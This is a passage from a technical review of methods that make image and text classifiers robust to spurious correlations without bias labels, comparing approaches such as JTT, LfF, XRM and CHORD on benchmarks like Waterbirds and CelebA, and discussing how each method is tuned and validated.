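On Waterbirds and CelebA, the best methods that train without bias labels have nearly caught up with group DRO, and there is little left to gain. Researchers still report results on both datasets. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses them along with Colored MNIST and CivilComments.

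*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSF, which uses a normally trained network instead of a weak learner's mistakes. It looks for examples whose features lie closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of their own. In a simple model of the data, the researchers prove that these are the bias-conflicting examples if B²(2ρ − 1) > 1, the same condition under which the bias dominates early training in the two-weight model described above. NSF then learns to suppress the features that separate these examples from the rest of their class, which takes seconds.

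On a set of chest X-rays, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 60.4% for JTT. On Waterbirds, NSF has an advantage that is easy to miss, because it learns its correction from the balanced validation images, half of which are bias-conflicting. The paper's comparison also lists JTT and Correct-N-Contrast as using no bias labels for validation, but *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classes both as needing them, which agrees with how Liu and colleagues tuned JTT.

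Methods that use neither bias labels nor retraining have so far achieved much less. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) corrects a trained model at test time, raising worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA.

Other methods still use early-stopped models as a component. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) looks for an unbiased part within a network that has already been trained in the standard way. When it has no bias labels for CelebA, it instead uses the predictions of a model trained for one epoch, as JTT would.

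Most of the figures above come from fully retrained ResNet-50 models. Many current systems keep a large pretrained model fixed and train only a small classifier on its output, and debiasing works less well there. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compared debiasing methods on the fixed features of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. On UrbanCars, a benchmark of car photographs, most methods had lower worst-group accuracy than a linear classifier with no debiasing.

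## When does a weak learner point to the wrong examples?

A weak learner is useful only if the examples it gets wrong are mostly bias-conflicting. This may not hold if the model learns too much of the task or memorises the exceptions to the bias, or if the data contain wrong labels, several biases or very little bias.

### An auxiliary model that is too strong

Sanh and colleagues repeated their product-of-experts experiment on MNLI with auxiliary models of 4 million to 41 million parameters. As the auxiliary model grew, the main model's HANS accuracy rose up to a point, while its MNLI accuracy fell slightly at first and then steeply. With the largest auxiliary model, the main model was right on 97% of the HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, on 3% of the pairs where it does, and on 28% of MNLI examples.

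A model with these scores predicts non-entailment for almost every HANS pair. Its average accuracy on HANS is 50%, the same as guessing, and its MNLI accuracy is below the 33% that guessing would give. The model would seem almost fully debiased if we looked only at its 97% accuracy on the non-entailment pairs, where standard BERT scores 27%.

The larger auxiliary model gets more training examples confidently right, and the product of experts removes nearly all of those examples' influence on the main model. The few examples that the auxiliary model gets confidently wrong then dominate the main model's training. Many of these are probably ambiguous or mislabelled, because a model that has learned most of the task no longer makes most of its errors on examples where a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

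A score below guessing also suggests that the auxiliary model was overconfident. An overconfident auxiliary model makes the main model overcorrect, as the miscalibrated bias-only models described earlier did.

The 41-million-parameter model is less than 40% of BERT's size, so an auxiliary model can be much smaller than the main model and still be too strong.

### Too few bias-conflicting examples

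A perfectly biased auxiliary model doesn't help if hardly any examples contradict the bias. In the experiment with a label-revealing prefix described earlier, TinyBERT's validation accuracy fell to 0% once the prefix was right in 90% of the 20,000 training examples. (Sanh and colleagues describe the validation prefixes as random, but a model that followed random prefixes would be right a third of the time, so the 0% is hard to explain.) TinyBERT was thus fully biased, but the main model still did worse near perfect correlation, where few examples contradict the prefix (only 200 at 99%).

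*Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests how few conflicting examples are enough if the main model's training uses them well. Weighting the aligned and conflicting examples to have equal influence works only at first, because the network soon memorises the few conflicting ones, which then produce little gradient. Suppose a batch has 200 aligned and 4 conflicting images, so each aligned image gets a weight of 4/200 = 0.02 and each conflicting image a weight of 1. Once the network has memorised the conflicting images, the shortfall 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct label, might be 0.01 on each of them and 0.05 on each aligned image. The weighted totals are then 0.04 and 0.20, so the aligned images have five times the influence and the bias returns.

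Their method, gradient alignment, recomputes the weight of the aligned examples for every batch:

r = (sum of 1 − p_y over conflicting examples) / (γ · sum of 1 − p_y over aligned examples)

where γ is a constant between about 1 and 2. With γ = 1, the weight in the example drops from 0.02 to 0.004 and the two totals are equal again.

The table shows accuracy on unbiased test images for Colored MNIST with ten digit classes.

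| Conflicting images among 60,000 | Standard training | Fixed weights | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 32.8 | 56.0 | 68.0 |
| 60 | 18.3 | 27.3 | 60.0 |
| 30 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 53.9 |

Thirty images therefore carry a lot of information about the intended feature. But both weighting methods received the true list of conflicting images in this experiment, so the scores show what is possible if a weak learner finds them all.

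Another remedy is to learn more from the plentiful aligned images. Zhao and colleagues added a second task, predicting how many degrees they had rotated an image, that can't be solved using colour or image quality. On two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, each with 99.5% aligned images, this raised the accuracy of their full method from 34.3% to 44.5% on one and from 40.5% to 48.6% on the other.

### When the auxiliary model learns the exceptions

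LfF trains its auxiliary network with generalised cross-entropy (GCE) so that the network ignores the exceptions to the bias. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, found that this only partly works. They compared LfF's usual network with one trained on explicit bias labels, using Colored MNIST and a biased set of faces in which 1% of the images conflict with the bias. The usual network was more accurate on unbiased test images, so it had learned something about the intended feature from that 1%. As a result, the weights it gave to conflicting and aligned images differed less, and the main model was less accurate.

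Their repair, BiasEnsemble, removes the suspected exceptions before the auxiliary network trains:

1. Train several networks, for example five, with GCE for a small number of steps, each from different random starting weights.
2. Let each network flag the examples whose correct label it gives a probability below a threshold.
3. Drop every example that a majority of the networks flag, and train the auxiliary network on the rest.
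4. Use that network to weight all the training examples, including the dropped ones, for the main model.

One auxiliary network isn't enough, because a bias such as gender consists of many visual cues. When Lee and colleagues mapped which parts of a face each network used, one relied on the lips and another on the hairstyle. Averaging several auxiliary networks without dropping any examples didn't work, because each still learned from the exceptions to the bias as training went on.

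Lee and colleagues report consistent gains, but *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results. Adding BiasEnsemble to LfF raised average accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.6% to 67.6% but lowered it on Corrupted CIFAR-10 from 39.0% to 36.6%. On NICO, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts, the score fell from 51.7% to 44.1%.

Zhao and colleagues directly measured how well auxiliary models find the conflicting examples. They ranked the training images by how little probability each model gave to the correct label, then computed average precision, which is 100% if every conflicting image ranks above every aligned one. A random ranking would score about 2% on their Colored MNIST and 1% on their CelebA.

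One scoring method uses two auxiliary networks. Each trains only on images whose correct label it predicts with confidence. If one network is confident about an image and the other isn't, the confident one may have memorised an exception, so a reversed gradient step makes it unlearn that image. The final score averages both networks' predictions over all epochs, so there is no need to choose when to stop training.

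The last two columns show the main model's accuracy on unbiased test data after gradient alignment with each ranking.

| Auxiliary model | Average precision, Colored MNIST | Average precision, CelebA | Main model, Colored MNIST | Main model, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 27.0 | 13.3 | 49.2 | 78.9 |
| Early stopping, as in JTT | 45.6 | 47.9 | 58.9 | 86.2 |
| GCE, as in LfF | 37.0 | 27.8 | 76.6 | 84.2 |
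| GCE, averaged over epochs | 89.3 | 52.1 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Two networks with unlearning | 98.8 | 67.6 | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| None (main model trained normally) | – | – | 73.6 | 77.4 |

On Colored MNIST, two of the rankings made the main model worse than no debiasing. Zhao and colleagues set each ranking's cut-off so that nearly all flagged images were conflicting. With that cut-off, early stopping flagged only about 26 of the 1,200 conflicting images (2.2%), and training treated the rest as aligned and reduced their weight. The early-stopping ranking is thus less reliable than JTT's results suggest, although JTT uses a looser cut-off that flags more conflicting examples but also many aligned ones.

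Even the best method did much worse on photographs. On CelebA, it flagged half of the conflicting faces, and about one in five of the faces it flagged was aligned.

### Hard and mislabelled examples

A weak learner misclassifies examples for many reasons, including wrong labels as well as conflicts with the bias. Suppose 1% of the examples in a two-class dataset conflict with the bias and 5% of all labels are wrong. A weak learner that follows the bias perfectly then misclassifies the correctly labelled conflicting examples, which are 0.95% of the data, and the mislabelled aligned examples, which are 4.95%. Mislabelled examples therefore make up 84% of its errors.

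Putting extra weight on such an error set could even reverse the bias. In Waterbirds, the set would contain landbirds on water and a larger number of waterbirds on water that were mislabelled as landbirds. Water would appear with the label "landbird" in all of these images, while the bird's shape would contradict the label in most of them.

The techniques for keeping an auxiliary model biased can't separate bias-conflicting examples from mislabeled ones. Both GCE and Zhao and colleagues' unlearning step come from research on wrong labels, and Lee and colleagues describe conflicting examples as noise to the auxiliary model. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) is aimed at both problems together.

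Correctly labelled examples can also be hard for reasons unrelated to bias. Zhao and colleagues trained models on an unbiased version of Colored MNIST, where standard training reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for their own method and 95.1% for LfF. They explain that when there is no bias, their method treats hard images as bias-conflicting and emphasises them.

Conversely, a measure of difficulty can mostly reflect the bias. Fazla and Hashemi studied scores used to pick informative training examples, including EL2N, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. On Waterbirds, removing an image's background changed its score considerably, so a common bird in an unusual place could count as harder than an unusual bird in a common place.

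They also prove why this happens in a simplified network. If the bias feature is strong enough to dominate early training, then for some time every aligned example has an expected loss below log 2 (the loss of a random guess between two classes), and every conflicting example has an expected loss above it. This is true however hard the intended feature is to recognise. Any score that rises with the loss therefore separates the examples by bias first.

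Their solution scores each feature separately. The first network learns the bias, with extra weight on the examples with the lowest loss. A second network then trains in a product of experts with the first. The first network's average loss over training gives the score for the bias feature, and the second's gives the score for the intended feature. For the 100 Waterbirds images with the highest intended-feature scores, those scores closely matched the ones from a network trained on the birds alone (a cosine similarity of 0.92).

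Fazla and Hashemi then used the two scores to choose 10% of the training data for an ordinary model. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of models trained on other selections of the same size. MetaShift is a set of photographs in which the typical context of a class changes, and UrbanCars is a synthetic set of car images.

| Selected examples | Waterbirds | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
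|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.2 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Highest EL2N scores | 88.1 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Two separate scores | 91.9 | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| Random, balanced with bias labels | 92.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |

Choosing the hardest examples by EL2N worked well on Waterbirds, where most of them are presumably bias-conflicting, but did far worse than random selection on the other two datasets. A rule that treats hard examples as bias-conflicting can therefore seem reliable on Waterbirds and fail on other datasets. The experiment did not include wrong labels, which could raise both scores.

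### Several biases at once

A weak learner tends to learn the easiest bias first, so its mistakes identify only the examples that conflict with that bias. Suppose one bias feature predicts the correct label in 99% of the examples and a second, independent one does so in 95%. Among the 1% of examples that conflict with the first feature, the second is still correct 95% of the time. A main model trained with more weight on those examples can stop relying on the first feature and rely on the second instead.

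LfF did this on a version of Colored MNIST with separate colours on the left and right of each image. The left colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, and the right colour in 95%. Zhao and colleagues list LfF's accuracy alongside their own method's.

| Left colour | Right colour | LfF | Two networks and gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Conflicting | Aligned | 98.6 | 96.1 |
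| Aligned | Conflicting | 4.7 | 89.7 |
| Conflicting | Conflicting | 5.1 | 24.3 |

LfF removed almost all of the main model's reliance on the left colour, but the model then depended almost entirely on the right one. The newer method handled either bias alone but failed on most images where both colours were misleading.

This problem is called the Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the title of a 2023 paper by Li and colleagues, who found that mitigating one shortcut can amplify others. They also introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object predict whether a car is an urban or country type.

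*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) deals with the biases one after another. It trains one network and removes each example from training once the network gives the correct label a high enough probability. This first removes the examples that agree with the easiest bias. The network must then learn the next easiest feature to fit the remaining examples, and the process repeats until mainly the intended feature is left. Giving easy examples extra weight keeps these stages separate. The order of removal ranks the examples from most to least biased.

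On UrbanCars, this ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 with the true order, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Ranking examples by how soon a model learned them in ordinary training gave 0.12. Removing the learned examples, without the extra weights, raised the correlation to 0.79.

A contrastive loss then trains the main model to give similar representations to examples of different rank, which are less likely to share a bias. In the next table, the CelebA task is to recognise a smile, and the bias features are age and gender. The average gap is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both bias features stop matching the label.

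| Method | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, average gap | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 33.2 | −31.9 | 36.0 | −22.8 |
| LfF | 35.6 | −31.1 | 35.5 | −22.6 |
| JTT | 33.3 | −20.5 | 38.7 | −26.8 |
| Sebra | 73.8 | −10.6 | 65.3 | −9.8 |
| Group DRO, with bias labels | 75.7 | −10.3 | 37.9 | −5.8 |

JTT narrowed the average gap on UrbanCars by a third but did not improve the worst group, as one would expect if it reduced one bias and kept the other. Sebra came close to group DRO on UrbanCars without using bias labels in training. Its large lead in the worst group on CelebA is harder to interpret, because group DRO had the smallest average gap there. Every method compared, including Sebra, used a small labelled validation set to choose its settings.

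### Seven biases and eight methods

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, ran the broadest test with several biases. They built Biased MNIST, where each image is a grid of nine cells and one cell contains the target digit. In the training images, seven properties predict the digit: its colour and position, the background colour, the type and colour of a texture, and the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells. Each property has its usual value for that digit in 70% of the training images. In the test images, none of them predicts the digit.

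They used the same network for all methods on each dataset and tuned each method on validation data for accuracy averaged equally over all groups. The table gives this average on the test data. GQA is a dataset of questions about images, and its results here weight rare and common answers equally.

| Method | Bias labels in training? | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
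| LfF | No | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |
| Weighting groups by size | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Learning Not to Learn | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |

Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs so that a dominant feature doesn't stop the network from learning others. Learning Not to Learn trains a representation from which a second network can't recover the bias. Invariant risk minimisation trains the network to use features that work equally well in every group.

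No method did best on every dataset. LfF gained 14.6 points on Biased MNIST but lost 2.5 on CelebA, and its 0.3-point gain on GQA means little because each model there was trained only once. Every method that used bias labels scored below standard training on both Biased MNIST and GQA. RUBi received the bias labels instead of a branch that sees only the question, so its GQA score doesn't reflect how the original method performs.

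On Biased MNIST, the labels covered one of the seven properties in each run, and the scores are averages over the seven runs. Group weighting, group DRO and RUBi reduced reliance on the labelled property but not on the other six. Labelling more properties didn't solve the problem, and for most of these methods it lowered accuracy further. With all seven labelled, there are at least ten million possible groups, nearly all of them empty.

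The number of groups mattered on GQA too. RUBi scored 44.1% when the labels only separated rare answers from common ones, but 5.6% with 115 groups of questions.

LfF's success on Biased MNIST is consistent with its failure with two colours. Each of the seven biases in Biased MNIST is right in only 70% of the images. If the biases are independent, only 8% of the images agree with all seven, and the other 92% contain evidence against at least one. The network also matters. It made little use of the digit's position until Shrestha and colleagues added layers that encode coordinates. The accuracy gap between usual and unusual positions then grew from 2–9 points to 11–26.

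They also tested how much the results depend on the data used for tuning. For each method they trained nine models with different learning rates and weight penalties, and picked the one with the highest

Acc(α) = Σ_g p_g^α · (accuracy on group g) / Σ_g p_g^α

where p_g is the group's share of the data. Setting α = 1 weights the groups as in the training data, α = 0 weights them equally, and a negative α favours rare groups. With the group sizes of the CelebA training set, blond men would count for 0.9% of the score at α = 1, 25% at α = 0 and 91% at α = −1.

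For group weighting, group DRO and RUBi, α affected accuracy on blond men more than on the other groups. LfF's accuracy varied widely on all groups. At its published setting, q = 0.7 in the GCE loss, LfF classified 86% of the blond men correctly but did poorly on everyone else. Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce LfF's published results. The best setting they found was q = 0.1, which makes GCE close to ordinary cross-entropy.

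### Biases that are weaker or rarer than in benchmarks

In Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, every image has a feature that strongly predicts the label. Kuang and colleagues argue that most real data are different, and they separate two quantities to show it. The magnitude of a bias feature's value a is the divergence between the overall distribution of labels and the distribution among examples with that value:

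magnitude(a) = KL( P(y), P(y | a) )

A value's magnitude is zero if the value gives no information about the label. Prevalence is the share of examples with at least one value whose magnitude exceeds a threshold.

At a threshold of 0.1, the usual benchmarks have a prevalence of 1. The prevalence is 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a dataset of reoffending scores for criminal defendants. For hair colour in CelebA it is 0.42, because only the men, who are 42% of the faces, exceed the threshold. The magnitude is 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women, using natural logarithms and the group sizes given earlier.

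Kuang and colleagues also show mathematically that both values of a binary bias feature can strongly predict the label only if the feature and the label are about equally common and both close to evenly split. Suppose half of the photographs in a dataset belong to class A, and a cue appears in 4% of all photographs, always with class A. Among the photographs without the cue, 48% still belong to class A, so the cue's absence barely helps predict the class.

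When most examples are neutral, neither aligned with the bias nor conflicting with it, the auxiliary model can fit them only by learning the intended feature. LfF then gives these examples low weights because their auxiliary loss is low, so the main model learns little from most of the useful data.

The table shows accuracy on balanced test data. "Weak" and "strong" refer to magnitude, "rare" and "common" to prevalence.

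| Method | Colored MNIST: weak, rare | Strong, rare | Strong, common | Corrupted CIFAR-10: weak, rare | Strong, rare | Strong, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.7 | 89.8 | 53.4 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 35.4 |
| LfF | 69.7 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 54.1 | 39.0 |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 83.5 | 82.3 | 67.6 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 36.6 |
| LfF with destroyed features | 91.1 | 89.1 | 68.0 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 41.5 |

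LfF helped only when the bias was both strong and common, as in the usual benchmarks. In the other cases it lost 9 to 27 points of accuracy, and its accuracy on the conflicting examples also fell. On Colored MNIST without bias, it reached 70.2%, compared with 94.1% for standard training. Zhao and colleagues found a much smaller loss of under three points, so the damage depends heavily on the network and training settings.

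The last row shows Kuang and colleagues' fix, which destroys the intended feature in the auxiliary model's training data. They shuffle patches in images, which breaks up the object's shape, and shuffle words in text. This leaves the auxiliary model little besides the bias to learn from. Using this method doesn't require knowing the bias, but it does require knowing what kind of feature the task depends on.

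When the bias is rare, the repair mostly undoes the harm that LfF causes. Average accuracy is still slightly below standard training's, but accuracy on the conflicting examples of Colored MNIST rose from 85.2% to 90.6% when the bias was strong and rare.

Adding the repair to JTT gave similar results on data with natural biases. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.1% to 81.6% on CelebA, from 59.5% to 65.9% on CivilComments, and from 73.0% to 75.7% on MNLI. The MNLI result was still below the 76.4% of standard training.

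Shuffling also destroys biases that depend on shape or word order, such as the one in HANS pairs whose second sentence consists of consecutive words from the first. And it leaves some legitimate evidence in place, as in He and colleagues' bag-of-words model.

The claim that real biases are usually weak and rare is based on only a few datasets, and Kuang and colleagues measured only the known biases in each. A dataset may have many rare biases that together affect most of its examples. But people training a model on new data don't know the prevalence of bias in advance, and LfF can do more harm than good when that prevalence is low.

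## Can these methods be tuned without any bias labels?

Most weak-learner methods use no bias labels in training, but researchers choose their settings by worst-group accuracy on bias-labelled validation data. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of this choice by tuning three methods twice, once by average and once by worst-group validation accuracy, and comparing worst-group accuracy on the test set.

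| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned by average accuracy, all three score below the same study's standard model, which scored 72.6% and 47.2%. This comparison favors the standard model, because Liu and colleagues tuned it by worst-group accuracy.

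*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) compares methods without bias labels for validation. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 63.9% for standard training, 58.9% for JTT and 56.9% for LfF. The JTT and LfF scores come from earlier papers, and the LfF score on Waterbirds is 75.0%, far from the 44.1% above. The accuracy lost by tuning without bias labels therefore depends on the exact tuning procedure, but neither method was reliably better than standard training.

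### Why average accuracy favours the wrong settings

Tuning for average accuracy tends to select settings that debias less, because rare groups barely affect the average and debiasing usually lowers accuracy on common ones. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the images. Raising accuracy on them from 62.5% to 86.7% adds only 0.3 points to an average that uses the training proportions. Losing half a point on landbirds on land, which are 73% of the images, cancels that gain.

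JTT becomes more like standard training when the first network trains longer, the error set gets less extra weight, or the penalty on large network weights is weaker. Liu and colleagues found that tuning by average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and longer training. On Waterbirds, they tried penalties from 0.0001 to 1 and selected 1 for JTT when tuning by worst-group accuracy.

LfF also has a setting, q, that controls how strongly training downweights examples its auxiliary network gets wrong. Nam and colleagues did not tune q, but Liu and colleagues did, and the best value was 0.5 on both image datasets, 0.1 on MNLI and 0.00001 on CivilComments. At 0.00001, the loss is practically ordinary cross-entropy, so for CivilComments, tuning on labelled validation data in effect switched off the part of LfF that keeps the auxiliary network biased.

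The make-up of the validation set also matters. A plain average over the balanced validation images of Waterbirds would favor debiased models far more than the usual average, which weights each group by its share of the training data.

### How many labels tuning needs

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT by worst-group accuracy on smaller parts of the validation sets.

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
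|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| 1/5 | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| 1/10 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| 1/20 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

119 labelled images were enough on Waterbirds and 993 on CelebA. Accuracy dropped only when the Waterbirds set was cut to a twentieth, about 60 images. Only about seven of those would show a waterbird on land, so one mistake changes the measured accuracy for that group by 14 points. The caption of the original table places the drop on CelebA, which contradicts the numbers.

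Tuning worked even though the CelebA sample probably contained no more than about nine blond men, because the choice was easy. The only candidates were one or two epochs for the first network and three combinations of learning rate and penalty, and the differences between good and bad settings were large. On Waterbirds, the search covered only 40, 50 and 60 epochs. People with a new dataset would first have to find a sensible range, which might take more labels.

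People who have labelled validation data might also get better results by training on it. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a small labelled set is enough to retrain the last layer of a standard network. Zhao and Zhang (2026) report in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* that last-layer retraining reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, well above JTT with the same kind of labels.

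### Tuning on the test set

Language datasets often have no bias labels, and challenge sets are the closest substitute. Ghaddar and colleagues tuned on challenge sets. Clark and colleagues, following earlier work on VQA-CP, did the same for learned-mixin+H. The other losses in their comparison had no comparable setting to tune, so the tuning favoured only learned-mixin+H.

A challenge set used in this way gives a method much the same information as bias labels, because it shows which feature no longer predicts the label. The search then selects the settings that make the model rely least on that feature.

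### Rules based on the auxiliary model alone

Utama and colleagues avoided the challenge sets with a rule for accepting a weak learner. They trained copies of BERT for one to five epochs on 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 examples, and looked for a copy that met two conditions:

- Its accuracy on training examples it had not seen was about 60% to 70%.
- It gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9.

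The first condition excludes copies that have learned too much of the task, and the second excludes those with low-confidence predictions, which would have little effect on the main model. This rule led to the sample sizes given earlier, 2,000 examples for MNLI and 500 for QQP.

This rule uses only class labels, but the accuracy range doesn't carry over to every dataset. On Waterbirds, a model that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training images, and one that always answers "landbird" is right on 77%. A weak learner with 65% accuracy would have learned neither the bias nor the task. Setting a suitable range requires some idea of how well the bias predicts the label, which is hard to know when the bias is unknown.

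In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues introduce TAB, a method with no settings to tune. TAB identifies the examples affected by the bias using a helper model's whole training history, so there is no stopping time to choose. It then builds a training set with balanced groups. They report better worst-group accuracy without any group information or model selection.

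### Inferring the validation groups

Another approach still tunes for worst-group accuracy but uses inferred groups instead of the true ones. However, inferring groups from a model's errors again requires choosing when to stop training that model. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues found that groups inferred from errors led to 79% worst-group accuracy with exactly the right stopping time and 68% without early stopping.

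Their own method, XRM, works as follows:

1. Split the training data into two random halves and train one network on each. Every example is then new to one of the two networks, called twins.
2. At each step, let the twin that has not trained on an example predict its class, and replace the example's label with that prediction with probability (p − 1/K) · K/(K − 1), where p is the twin's confidence and K the number of classes.
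3. Continue training both twins on the changed labels.
4. At the end, put every example that either twin misclassifies in one set and the rest in another. Combined with the class labels, these sets define the groups.

With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 gives a label-replacement probability of 0.8, and a confidence of 0.5 gives zero. If one twin confidently classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the image will soon have the label "landbird", and the other twin will learn from it to associate land with landbirds. Both twins become more biased as training continues, so there is no need to stop them early.

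The twins also have settings to tune, and Pezeshki and colleagues choose those that leave the most labels changed at the end of training. On Waterbirds, this count rose and fell with the final model's worst-group accuracy. They needed bias labels to check that, but the rule can be applied without them. Mislabelled or ambiguous examples can also produce confident mistakes, so the rule could favour twins that react to such examples.

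Step 4 also works for validation images, so people can tune the main model by worst-group accuracy on the inferred groups. Group DRO averaged 80.4% over the four datasets with the inferred groups and 80.5% with the true groups. Other training methods benefited less. Discarding examples until all groups were the same size gave 44.6% on CivilComments with the inferred groups, compared with 71.1% with the true ones.

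Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, infer the bias from a representation instead of from early errors. For their method, uLA, they first train a network on the images without class labels, by a technique called self-supervised learning. They then fit a linear classifier on top of it to predict the class. Because this classifier is so simple, they expect its predictions to follow the bias, and they use its predicted class z in place of a bias label. The main model trains with the probabilities

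softmax(main model's scores + log P(y | z))

where P(y | z) comes from counting how often each class occurs with each prediction. This is a product of experts with a bias-only model that sees nothing but z. The same predictions replace the bias labels in the validation score, which determines the settings and when to stop. The self-supervised network has settings of its own, but Tsirigotis and colleagues choose them by ordinary validation accuracy.

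They also point out that most reweighting methods use group information in a less obvious way, because they need every combination of label and bias feature to occur in the training data. In photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects, they left out some combinations of shape and colour. Most methods then did no better than standard training at recognising the shapes, while uLA consistently did better.

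EVaLS, from *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), builds a balanced training set from examples on which a standard model has high loss and examples on which it has low loss. For validation, it replaces labelled groups with inferred subsets of the data that differ in how the bias relates to the label.

### What the newest methods use

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report using no bias labels at any stage. This is accurate in that users don't have to label any bias, but some of the methods get information in other ways.

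Zhao and Zhang train a network on a random 10% of the data, keep the half of each class that it classifies most confidently, and train a new network on those examples. They repeat the selection and retraining until they have a strongly biased model, then use its predictions as bias labels. They weight the main model's training examples to make these predictions equally distributed in every class. They choose among trained models by their accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels.

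On Waterbirds, worst-class accuracy helps reveal the bias because the validation set is balanced by background. The standard model of Liu and colleagues correctly classified 96.3% of the waterbirds on water but only 72.6% of those on land. Its accuracy on waterbirds would be about 84% on balanced data, but about 95% on data with the training proportions, which would hide its weakness on land.

Bias labels also played a part in the evidence for the fixed settings. Zhao and Zhang judged the 10% and the one half by how well the inferred groups matched the true ones on the benchmarks. Keeping half of each class gave the best match on CelebA, but keeping 70% was better on three other datasets. The differences were moderate, so the defaults may transfer well.

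*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHORD, an extension of the same group's NSF, which looks for examples that lie closer to another class's centre than to their own. CHORD uses each of several pretrained networks to find such outliers. It then tests each network's candidates on the model being debiased by removing the difference between the outliers and the rest of the class. Outliers that then move back to their own class count as bias-conflicting and get more weight when a new last layer is trained. CHORD uses fixed settings and the last checkpoint, so nobody selects a model by group accuracy, but every step after standard training uses the validation images.

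| Method | What the validation set is used for | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, no bias labels for tuning | Ordinary tuning | 71.2 | 48.3 |
| uLA | Tuning with inferred groups | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| XRM with group DRO | Tuning with inferred groups | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| Zhao and Zhang's method | Choosing by worst-class accuracy | 90.6 | 89.2 |
| NSF | Training the correction and last layer | 91.1 | 84.3 |
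| CHORD | Training the correction and last layer | 93.1 | 89.1 |

The Waterbirds results all benefit to some degree from the balanced validation set. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced, so its results are better evidence. Without labelled tuning data, the newer methods are far ahead of JTT there too. Part of CHORD's CelebA result comes from the proposals of six outside pretrained networks. It scored 84.3% with only the target model's own proposals, and 75.3% when random proposals replaced those from the pretrained networks.

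A test on speech recordings comes closer to the situation where the bias is unknown. Li and colleagues trained one model to recognise emotions and afterwards measured its worst-group accuracy for five ways of grouping the speakers by sex, race and age. CHORD raised worst-group accuracy for all five groupings, from an average of 59.6% to 67.0%.

The CHORD paper corrects the JTT entry in NSF's comparison table, but it still wrongly lists Correct-N-Contrast as using no bias labels for validation. It also wrongly lists uLA as needing them.

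### Why the data alone cannot identify the bias

Mucsányi and colleagues argued that the problem is unsolvable when every example is bias-aligned. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result in *ZIN*, that inputs and labels don't determine which feature is intended even when many examples are bias-conflicting.

Their example uses images of digits with two features, shape and colour. Each feature can indicate class 0 or class 1. Among 10,000 training images, the features match the label as follows:

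| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| Shape does not match | 2,125 | 375 |

Shape is right in 75% of the images and colour in 85%. Two different histories could have produced these counts.

- Shape is the intended feature and determines the label, except that 25% of the labels are wrong. The images come in equal numbers from two sources. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images from one source and 90% from the other, which averages 85%.
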